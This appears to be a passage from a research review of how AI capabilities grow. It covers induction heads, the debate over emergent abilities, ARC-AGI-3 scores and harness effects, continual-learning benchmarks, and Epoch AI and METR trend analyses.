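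An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions a character called Mira Voss and later uses the name "Mira" again. If each name is one token, the mechanism works like this:

1. At the first "Voss", a head in an earlier layer of the network stores the information that the previous token was "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head, in a later layer, gives most weight to positions where the stored token is also "Mira". This leads it to "Voss".
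3. The induction head copies "Voss" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next token.

This simple way of learning from the input works even if the name never appeared in the training data, because the procedure is the same whatever the two tokens are.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability), meaning the extra context typically multiplied the probability of the correct token by less than 1.2. The difference then rose to about 0.4 nats, or a factor of about 1.5. The rise happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for large models, and induction heads formed in the same period. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*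 (2025) still describes the transition as abrupt.

The evidence that induction heads caused the rise is strong for small models. In a standard transformer, induction heads need at least two layers, and one-layer models never became very good at in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational. The researchers had just 15 snapshots of each model's training, and some other component may have formed at the same time.

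The transition in which induction heads form is one of the closest things to a laboratory test of the claim in *Levels of AGI*. A model quickly acquires some ability to learn, and researchers can see whether the rest of its training then speeds up. Its average prediction error fell faster during the transition than just before or just after, so the speed-up was temporary, as in the jump reading. But the test is limited, because induction heads help a model use its input without changing the algorithm that adjusts its weights, so there was little reason to expect faster training afterwards. Some predictions also got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models predicted "Potter" less well after the transition.

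The score of about 0.4 nats was also similar for models of different sizes, and it stayed at that level for the rest of training. This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from examples. One explanation is that better models already predict the 50th token well. Olsson and colleagues point out that improving by a fixed amount is probably harder from a better starting point, so learning can keep improving while the score stays flat.

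### The variety of training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) investigated how many different tasks a model has to see in training before it can learn unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of input-output pairs, with one hidden rule behind each sequence. The model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

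In a simplified version, suppose training covers only the rules "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the test rule is "multiply by 3". The model is given two examples, 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, and must predict the output for 4. A model that has only learned to pick between its training rules would answer 8, because "multiply by 2" fits the examples better than "multiply by 5". A model that has learned to work out any multiplier would answer 12.

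In the real experiment, each rule consisted of eight hidden numbers, and the outputs included random noise. Models trained on up to about 64 rules behaved as if they were picking between the rules they knew. Models trained on more rules did better on unfamiliar ones, and those trained on about 32,000 came close to the best possible performance. Each model trained on 128 million sequences, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than its quantity.

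Performance improved smoothly as the number of rules grew, but the effect of training on more sequences per rule reversed at a threshold. Below about 16,000 rules, the extra sequences generally made models more specialised in the rules they already knew, while above about 32,000 they made models better at new rules. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per rule, the smooth improvement would become a sharp transition. The ability to learn may therefore appear gradually or abruptly depending on how much training data the model gets.

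The threshold also rose fairly slowly with the complexity of the rules. It only about quadrupled when the rules went from 8 hidden numbers to 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. If language worked the same way, a moderate variety of training tasks might be enough for a model to learn tasks very different from those it trained on. Raventós and colleagues leave this open, partly because it isn't clear how to divide a huge collection of text into tasks and count them. All their rules belonged to a single mathematical family, and once a model was near the best possible performance on that family, its progress could not keep accelerating.

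### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict it just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The table gives some of their examples, with training computation measured in arithmetic operations.

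| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Following instructions for unseen tasks | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

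The last example shows that results from smaller models can be misleading. GPT-3 performed at chance on this test, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its basic design was the cause. PaLM, a larger model, later succeeded without the redesign they had suggested.

Instruction following is closer to the ability to learn. Training on many tasks written as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, but it improved models with about 100 billion. Another team soon achieved a similar improvement in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore caution that better data or methods can lower the scale at which an ability emerges.

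Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A common method, exact match, gives credit only if every token of an answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting an answer of L tokens completely right is

exact-match accuracy = pᴸ

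Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation fits the general pattern. In the hypothetical example below, answers are 20 tokens long and each new model improves by the same amount per token.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12.2% |
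| 0.95 | 1 | 35.8% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of correct answers roughly triples at each step. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. On a 50-question test, the weakest model has a 56% chance of getting none right, so it may appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, progress in arithmetic became smooth. When they kept exact match but used many more questions, even the small models performed above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise. They also created a jump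 in image-recognition networks by giving credit only for labelling several images correctly in a row.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answers rose steadily with model size, while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where a model only has to choose between given options. The rising probabilities also didn't show at what scale scores would start to rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues said that they had explained only some of the published cases and that some abilities might still be emergent.

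The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on an all-or-nothing measure but gradual on a finer one. All-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter in practice, since a bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. Counting wrong tokens can also be misleading. If the answer to a sum is 5,801, then 5,802 and 1,801 both have one wrong digit, but the second is off by 4,000. Still, a forecaster who tracked accuracy per token could have predicted the rise from 1% to 36%. A model's usefulness can therefore jump while its underlying skill improves gradually, and a careful observer may be able to predict the jump.

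### Abrupt changes that smoother measures don't remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote the main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

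For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and still found the turning point. They also tried the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. It was already improving before the turning point and improved faster afterward.

The models could have made that early improvement by guessing less confidently, without learning any answers. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%. Its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. This also weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which jumps in the performance of a family of Google models disappeared when the researchers switched to the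 Brier score. Some of the smooth improvement could have come from less overconfident guessing.

Du and colleagues' result is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, but weaker evidence that they arrive suddenly, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster who had seen only the flat scores before that point would still not have predicted the rise.

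*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports more abrupt changes. Several measures of the models' text, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same point in training. Because these measures are continuous, scoring with a pass mark can't explain the sudden change. However, the models were small, and measures of text structure are weak evidence of how well the models could do useful tasks.

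*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments that trained many copies of the same model on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that handled longer numbers well and one that did badly. Depending on which seeds the researchers picked, performance could improve smoothly with model size or jump suddenly.

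Suppose, as a made-up example, that successful copies of a model score 95% and unsuccessful ones 5%, and that the share of successful copies rises from 10% for small models to 50% for medium ones and 90% for large ones. The average score then rises from 14% to 50% to 86%. But a developer who trains one model of each size would most likely see 5% for the small model and 95% for the large one, with the medium model equally likely to get either score. Since nobody trains dozens of copies of a frontier model, a jump between two generations could be partly luck.

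Many separate jumps may also have a common source. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, better in-context learning could make a group of tasks possible at once, as the jump reading predicts. How suddenly this happens would depend on how suddenly in-context learning itself improves, and Brown and colleagues' averages suggest that it improved fairly steadily with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

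### From training runs to calendar time

These experiments measure progress in tokens, training tasks, model size or loss rather than calendar time. A change that is abrupt on one of those scales can be slow or even invisible in frontier models over time.

Sudden changes within a training run are the clearest example of transitions that leave no jump in the public record. If induction heads form between 1% and 2% of the way through a run that lasts 100 days, the transition takes about a day. But developers normally release a model after training ends, long after this point, so users would never see one model without induction heads followed by another with them.

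When an ability improves between one model size and the next, the time this takes depends on how quickly developers scale up. GPT-3 used about 13 times as much training computation as the next smaller model in its family. At the fourfold yearly growth Patel estimates, an increase that large takes nearly two years. The improvement in arithmetic, which looks almost vertical on a chart of eight models, would then have been a steep increase over several product releases. Better data or methods could shorten that time by lowering the scale required.

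Abilities that improve smoothly with size can also jump between releases if a new model is much larger than earlier ones. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind, so its release could have produced such a jump. The cause would have been a developer's decision to spend much more at once, and the speed-up would have lasted only if later models had grown by equally large steps.

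Capability levels also combine many tasks, which usually smooths progress. The thresholds in Wei and colleagues' examples above span a factor of about 100 in training computation, or more than three years of progress if computation grows fourfold a year. If each task had its own threshold somewhere in that range, a general score would rise fairly steadily even if each ability appeared suddenly. The score would jump only if many tasks shared a threshold. Du and colleagues found four tests with nearly the same threshold, but two of those were the same mathematics problems in English and Chinese, and the other eight tests had no threshold.

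## Tests of how quickly systems learn new tasks

Researchers testing how quickly a system learns new skills have to give it tasks it has not practised and measure how much experience it needs. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) restates his definition and describes the tests built on it. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar board game and reach the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first person is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided that neither started with more relevant knowledge.

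### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first pair starts with a hollow blue square, and its inside turns yellow. The second pair starts with a red ring and a green bar, and only the inside of the ring turns yellow. In the third pair, a blue square has a gap in one side, and nothing changes. The new grid contains a closed loop and a C-shape, so the solver should fill the loop with yellow and leave the C unchanged. The solver needs some idea of objects and enclosure, but no facts or vocabulary.

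In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles, using a brute-force search through hand-written operations. Larger language models raised scores only slightly before reasoning models arrived in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each, up from 30. The best score on it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

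ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo or click. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, whose behaviour the player has to discover. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

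For each level a system completes, its score is

(human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The human figure comes from roughly the middle of the group who finished the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't add to the total. In a five-level game, levels 1 to 5 are weighted 1 to 5 respectively. Suppose a system matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as they do on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, then gets stuck on level 4. It scores 100%, 25% and 6% on the first three levels, and about 11% for the game.

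| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, private games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Progress didn't start at once. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two models 0.43% and 0.18%.

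Scores rise more steeply later partly because a player who fails a level never reaches the later ones, which count for most of the score. Suppose a system plays as efficiently as people and has the same chance of solving every level it reaches. As that chance rises in equal steps, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, its average score on five-level games goes from 0.8% to 4%, 12%, 30% and 69%. The real scores rise in a similar pattern, so they could reflect a fairly steady rise in reliability. But a rise in reliability from 10% to 90% in under six months would still be very fast.

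### What the harness contributes

The last two scores in the table come from the same model on the same day, so the difference between them isn't a gain over time. A *harness* is the software around a model that passes on what happens in the game, carries out the model's moves and determines what the model keeps from one turn to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries only the notes the model chooses to write from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations into summaries.

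The choice of harness greatly affects the score. OpenAI had already found that keeping private reasoning and adding summaries raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best result on the Standard harness.

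TNW also reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. For the more generous setup, the nearest earlier figure is Sol's 38.3%, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Astra's improvement is large in both comparisons.

The better harness depends on the purpose of the measurement. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they compare the result to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Remembering one's own reasoning seems more like ordinary memory than like using a calculator, so the Provider Adapter probably gives the fairer comparison with people. Measuring the speed of progress, however, requires using the same harness throughout, and the Standard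 one has the longer record.

A harness built for particular games is much weaker evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Anyone can study the 25 public games in advance, and the ARC Prize Foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Many custom systems now do well on these games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% from July 2026, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports clearing 143 of 183 levels with a median of 0.77 times as many actions as humans.

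### Practice, prior knowledge and computation

Astra needed less practice than people on the private games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Counting actions also avoids most of the problems of scale that affect benchmark scores.

The rise from 3.0% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that models had become better at learning, mainly because developers may have trained for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or which colour each number stood for, and the model's reasoning still used the correct colours. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions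 that pass a check. After enough of this training, a high score measures stored skill rather than fast learning.

The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes them better protected, but keeping them secret doesn't rule out practice on many invented games with the same format. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different complaint, that Astra's record depends on heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation can't easily explain the 62.7%, because the foundation's official runs use the same short prompt for every model.

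Some of the early failures may also have been mainly failures of perception rather than learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version scored 0.40% on the private games at launch, cleared every level of all five. The copies weren't exact, but the result suggests that the model could work out unfamiliar rules and had trouble reading the grids. The foundation had argued that the format wasn't the obstacle, because a model using the Duke harness could solve games in the same format. But that harness let the model process its game history with Python, which may have compensated for this weakness. Better perception could therefore explain part of the rise since March.

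Prior knowledge is hard to separate from learning. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the public games, and compared them with AI agents in five custom setups. People recognised 4.0% of the games' rules before seeing them in action, while the AI agents recognised 7.3% to 11.3%. The comparison is rough, since people don't say everything they notice. Still, correct guesses save actions without any learning, so a count of actions doesn't adjust for what a system already knows, as Chollet's definition does.

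The score also leaves out computation. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, and its Provider Adapter run cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Greenblatt's argument for a sudden jump to superhuman ability applies only to a system that learns from few examples and uses no more computation than a brain. Astra meets the first condition in these games, but the prices give no reason to think that it meets the second, although they are a poor guide to computation.

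### Other routes to fast learning

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) had already learned new tasks about as quickly as people in a narrower setting. It was trained by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, and could then adapt to unfamiliar tasks in that world by using its memory of recent attempts, without changing its weights. This is learning to learn, with the usual limit that the new tasks all belonged to the same family as the training tasks.

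*Test-time training* changes the model's weights. For an ARC puzzle, a program might rotate and recolour the example pairs to make hundreds of variants, train the model on them briefly and then ask for the answer. This approach reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA combined it with artificial training puzzles to win the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. The strongest of these systems discard the weight changes afterwards (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, *Continual-ARC*, 2026), so they would have to start from scratch if the same rule came up again.

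Two approaches from 2025 aim to let models retain what they learn. SEAL lets a language model direct its own weight updates by writing its own training material. Google's Nested Learning divides a model into parts that update at different speeds, so that the slow parts can retain old knowledge while the fast parts learn new material. Neither has yet produced a widely used system that keeps learning after deployment.

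### Learning that lasts beyond the session

Astra's score would be the same even if it forgot everything it had learned about a game when the game ended. This isn't yet continual learning by the standard in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026).

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored experience helps. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

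Each system was tested with and without its past experience to measure how much of the possible improvement it achieved. The best result across six fields was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest method, keeping the whole history in the input. At that rate, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would reach about 55 with it. The same model achieved 18.2% when it kept a notepad, and a dedicated memory system called ACE achieved 8.6% at the highest cost of any system tested. Agents often held on to early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong. The models tested are older than Astra and Opus 5, so newer ones may do better.

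The *Continual Learning Exam* of October 2026 tested agents including Opus 5 on 120 tasks. Each task is a sequence of five assignments in one job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of assignments and finish about 24% of tasks. Opus 5's totals are close to these, so they give no evidence that experience makes later assignments easier. Experience may still help, though, because the later assignments may be harder.

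Stored lessons can also hurt an agent's performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired different families of faulty code. When the agent kept a separate memory for each family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs with the tasks in random order, an agent with one shared memory did very slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. Byrnes worried that systems would lock in their mistakes during training, and stored notes can evidently cause a similar problem.

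Changing the weights brings back the older problem of forgetting. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than training on worked examples, which raised hopes that the problem would largely go away. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this in models that handle both images and text, using more recent material, and found that learning new tasks still badly damaged earlier abilities. Older tests may hide the damage because the model could have seen their material in its original training. Mixing old material into the new training helps, but it adds to the computation each update requires.

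### Notes and weights compared

Lenton and colleagues compared learning through notes with learning through weight changes on the same tasks. A system works through 200 ARC-style puzzles built on 25 rules, with each rule appearing in eight puzzles with different grids. The system gets one penalty point for each wrong answer or extra example, and 16 for failing a puzzle. The researchers then freeze the system and test it on new puzzles, some using the same 25 rules and some using new ones. The table shows the share of these penalty points that past experience helped Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, avoid.

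| What the system kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | nothing measurable | nothing measurable |
| Every example it had paid for | 37% | nothing measurable |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | nothing measurable |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved about 25% on familiar rules by using its own notes. It could have saved more, since it had written down a rule for every task, but the harness showed only six notes at a time and chose them before the task was known. The right rule was visible on only 40 of 154 occasions. The saving rose to 74% when GLM had expert instructions to write, check and reuse a program for each rule, but it still got no measurable benefit on new rules.

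The claim in *Levels of AGI* depends on improvement on new tasks, which only the weight changes produced. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 18 before training. Some of that gain came from learning to use the harness, because the untrained model solved 31 with a simpler one. Qwen learned by imitating the moves that GLM, a stronger model, would have made in the same situations. A frontier system has no stronger model to imitate, and the researchers' attempts to train Qwen without one failed.

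The experiment also gives a rough estimate of *a*, which in the earlier model of learning effort measures how much past tasks reduce the effort of learning the next one. Lenton and colleagues repeated the weight training with two and four users, each with 25 different rules. The effort needed for new puzzles fell to 71% of the untrained level after 25 rules, 60% after 50 and 61% after 100. The doubling from 25 to 50 rules implies an *a* of about 0.24, and the doubling from 50 to 100 implies an *a* of about zero. Both are far below the 1 needed for exponential growth.

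These values come from one small model and one type of puzzle, and they count only the amount of feedback used, not the amount of training. A hundred rules is also very few. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, models approached the best possible performance on unfamiliar rules only after training on tens of thousands of rules, so the benefit of adding rules could level off at a hundred and resume at a much larger number.

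## Benchmark trends: steady, bent or curving

If better learning speeds up progress in general, broad measures of capability should start rising faster around the time systems get better at learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether four such measures had sped up at all.

### Four metrics and eight curves

The four metrics were the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two that Epoch AI built from results in mathematics and on WeirdML V2. The analysis used the logarithms of the time horizons.

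| Metric | What it covers | First forecast made from | Acceleration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | many benchmarks, models since March 2022 | June 2024 | yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | mainly software and research tasks | January 2024 | yes |
| Combined Math Index | competition problems and much harder ones | September 2024 | yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | no |

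Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The table lists them from slowest to fastest growth, with t for time in years.

| Curve | Score at time t | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant for each group |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a breakpoint | changes once at most |
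| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The last five curves are versions of the rising-rate reading. The reasoning split combines the other two readings. Its lines don't have to meet, so it allows a jump when reasoning models arrive as well as a different rate afterwards.

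A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off the predictions were over the next six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and checked again, until it ran out of data. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI also tried several ways of preparing the data, and the main conclusions held.

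Across the three metrics that accelerated, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each metric, several curves with a rising rate also predicted well, so the results don't establish how fast progress is growing.

The comparison may favor the reasoning split, because Epoch AI chose that split in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had done unusually well. By contrast, the piecewise curve's breakpoint had to be estimated from the scores. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out intermediate steps and used more computation when answering. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

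Forecasters will need more data to tell a higher steady rate from one that keeps rising. Suppose one forecaster expects a gain of 14 ECI points every year, while another expects the rate to start at 14 and climb steadily by two points a year. Their forecasts differ by one point after a year, four after two years and nine after three. The 90% interval for a single leading model's score is about six points wide.

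### When the ECI bent

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis for the ECI with data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and another to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. If the non-reasoning line had continued, it would reach about 147 at the end of 2026, a score o3 achieved in April 2025.

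An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, instead dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-mini. This was the best-fitting breakpoint for two lines that had to meet. The rate was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the first reasoning models.

The April breakpoint does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, although the first one came out in September 2024. It is compatible with a jump and a change of rate in the autumn, because the method tends to date the change too early if progress also jumped. The method requires the two lines to meet, so the steeper one must start further back to reach the higher scores after the jump. The two lines in the September data, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024.

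The scores are another reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the whole change. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which set the next non-reasoning record in February 2024, scored only 126.5. A year later GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. Non-reasoning models gained almost nothing in the first year and 11 points in the second, which is close to the reasoning models' 14. The flat year after GPT-4 pulls the non-reasoning average down to 6 points a year. Part of that flatness could be measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

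The size of the acceleration also depends on where the comparison starts. The earlier study included models from before GPT-4 and found a rate of about 8 points a year before the speed-up. Its 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. This evidence makes a lasting rise in the rate likely, but "more than doubled" is only one plausible estimate of its size.

### METR's doubling times

Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of about seven months in METR's original estimate, and about four and three months in trends that use only recent models. Here too, the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. The table compares pairs of models using the METR figures in Epoch AI's earlier study.

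| Period | First and last model | 50% time horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to March 2023 | GPT-2, GPT-4 | 0.04 to 5.4 minutes | about 6 months |
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.4 to 19 minutes | about 8 months |
| June 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 to 289 minutes | about 4 months |

Progress was again slowest just after GPT-4. The GPT-2 figure is very rough, but if it is about right, the recent pace differs less from the average over the whole history than from the slow period just before it.

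The newest models matter most for detecting a change of rate, but their horizons are the least certain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 minutes to over 20 hours. The doubling time in the last row would be nearly seven months at the low end, the same as METR's original estimate, and less than three months at the high end. A trend fitted to all the models is more reliable than a comparison of two, but it can't show whether progress changed in the last few months.

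The intervals became so wide partly because METR ran short of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A model that can do nearly all of them has a long horizon, but it fails too few to show how long. METR added longer tasks in its January update. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes the quantity being estimated, so the new tasks could account for part of any bend in the trend.

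In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create new software tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. The researcher noted that agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect.

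METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays more detail from MIT Technology Review. METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

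If growth is still exponential, the doubling time isn't shrinking, so the update is better evidence that a fast rate has lasted into late 2026 than that the rate keeps rising.

### Reinforcement learning from a low base

The faster rate may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that developers made quick progress because they had spent very little on reinforcement learning before 2024 and could multiply that spending cheaply. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget.

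Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning and raises that amount tenfold every six months, while the total doubles. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 5% and then 25%, and another tenfold increase would exceed the whole budget. After that, the computation spent on it can only double every six months. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, progress from this source slows by about 70%.

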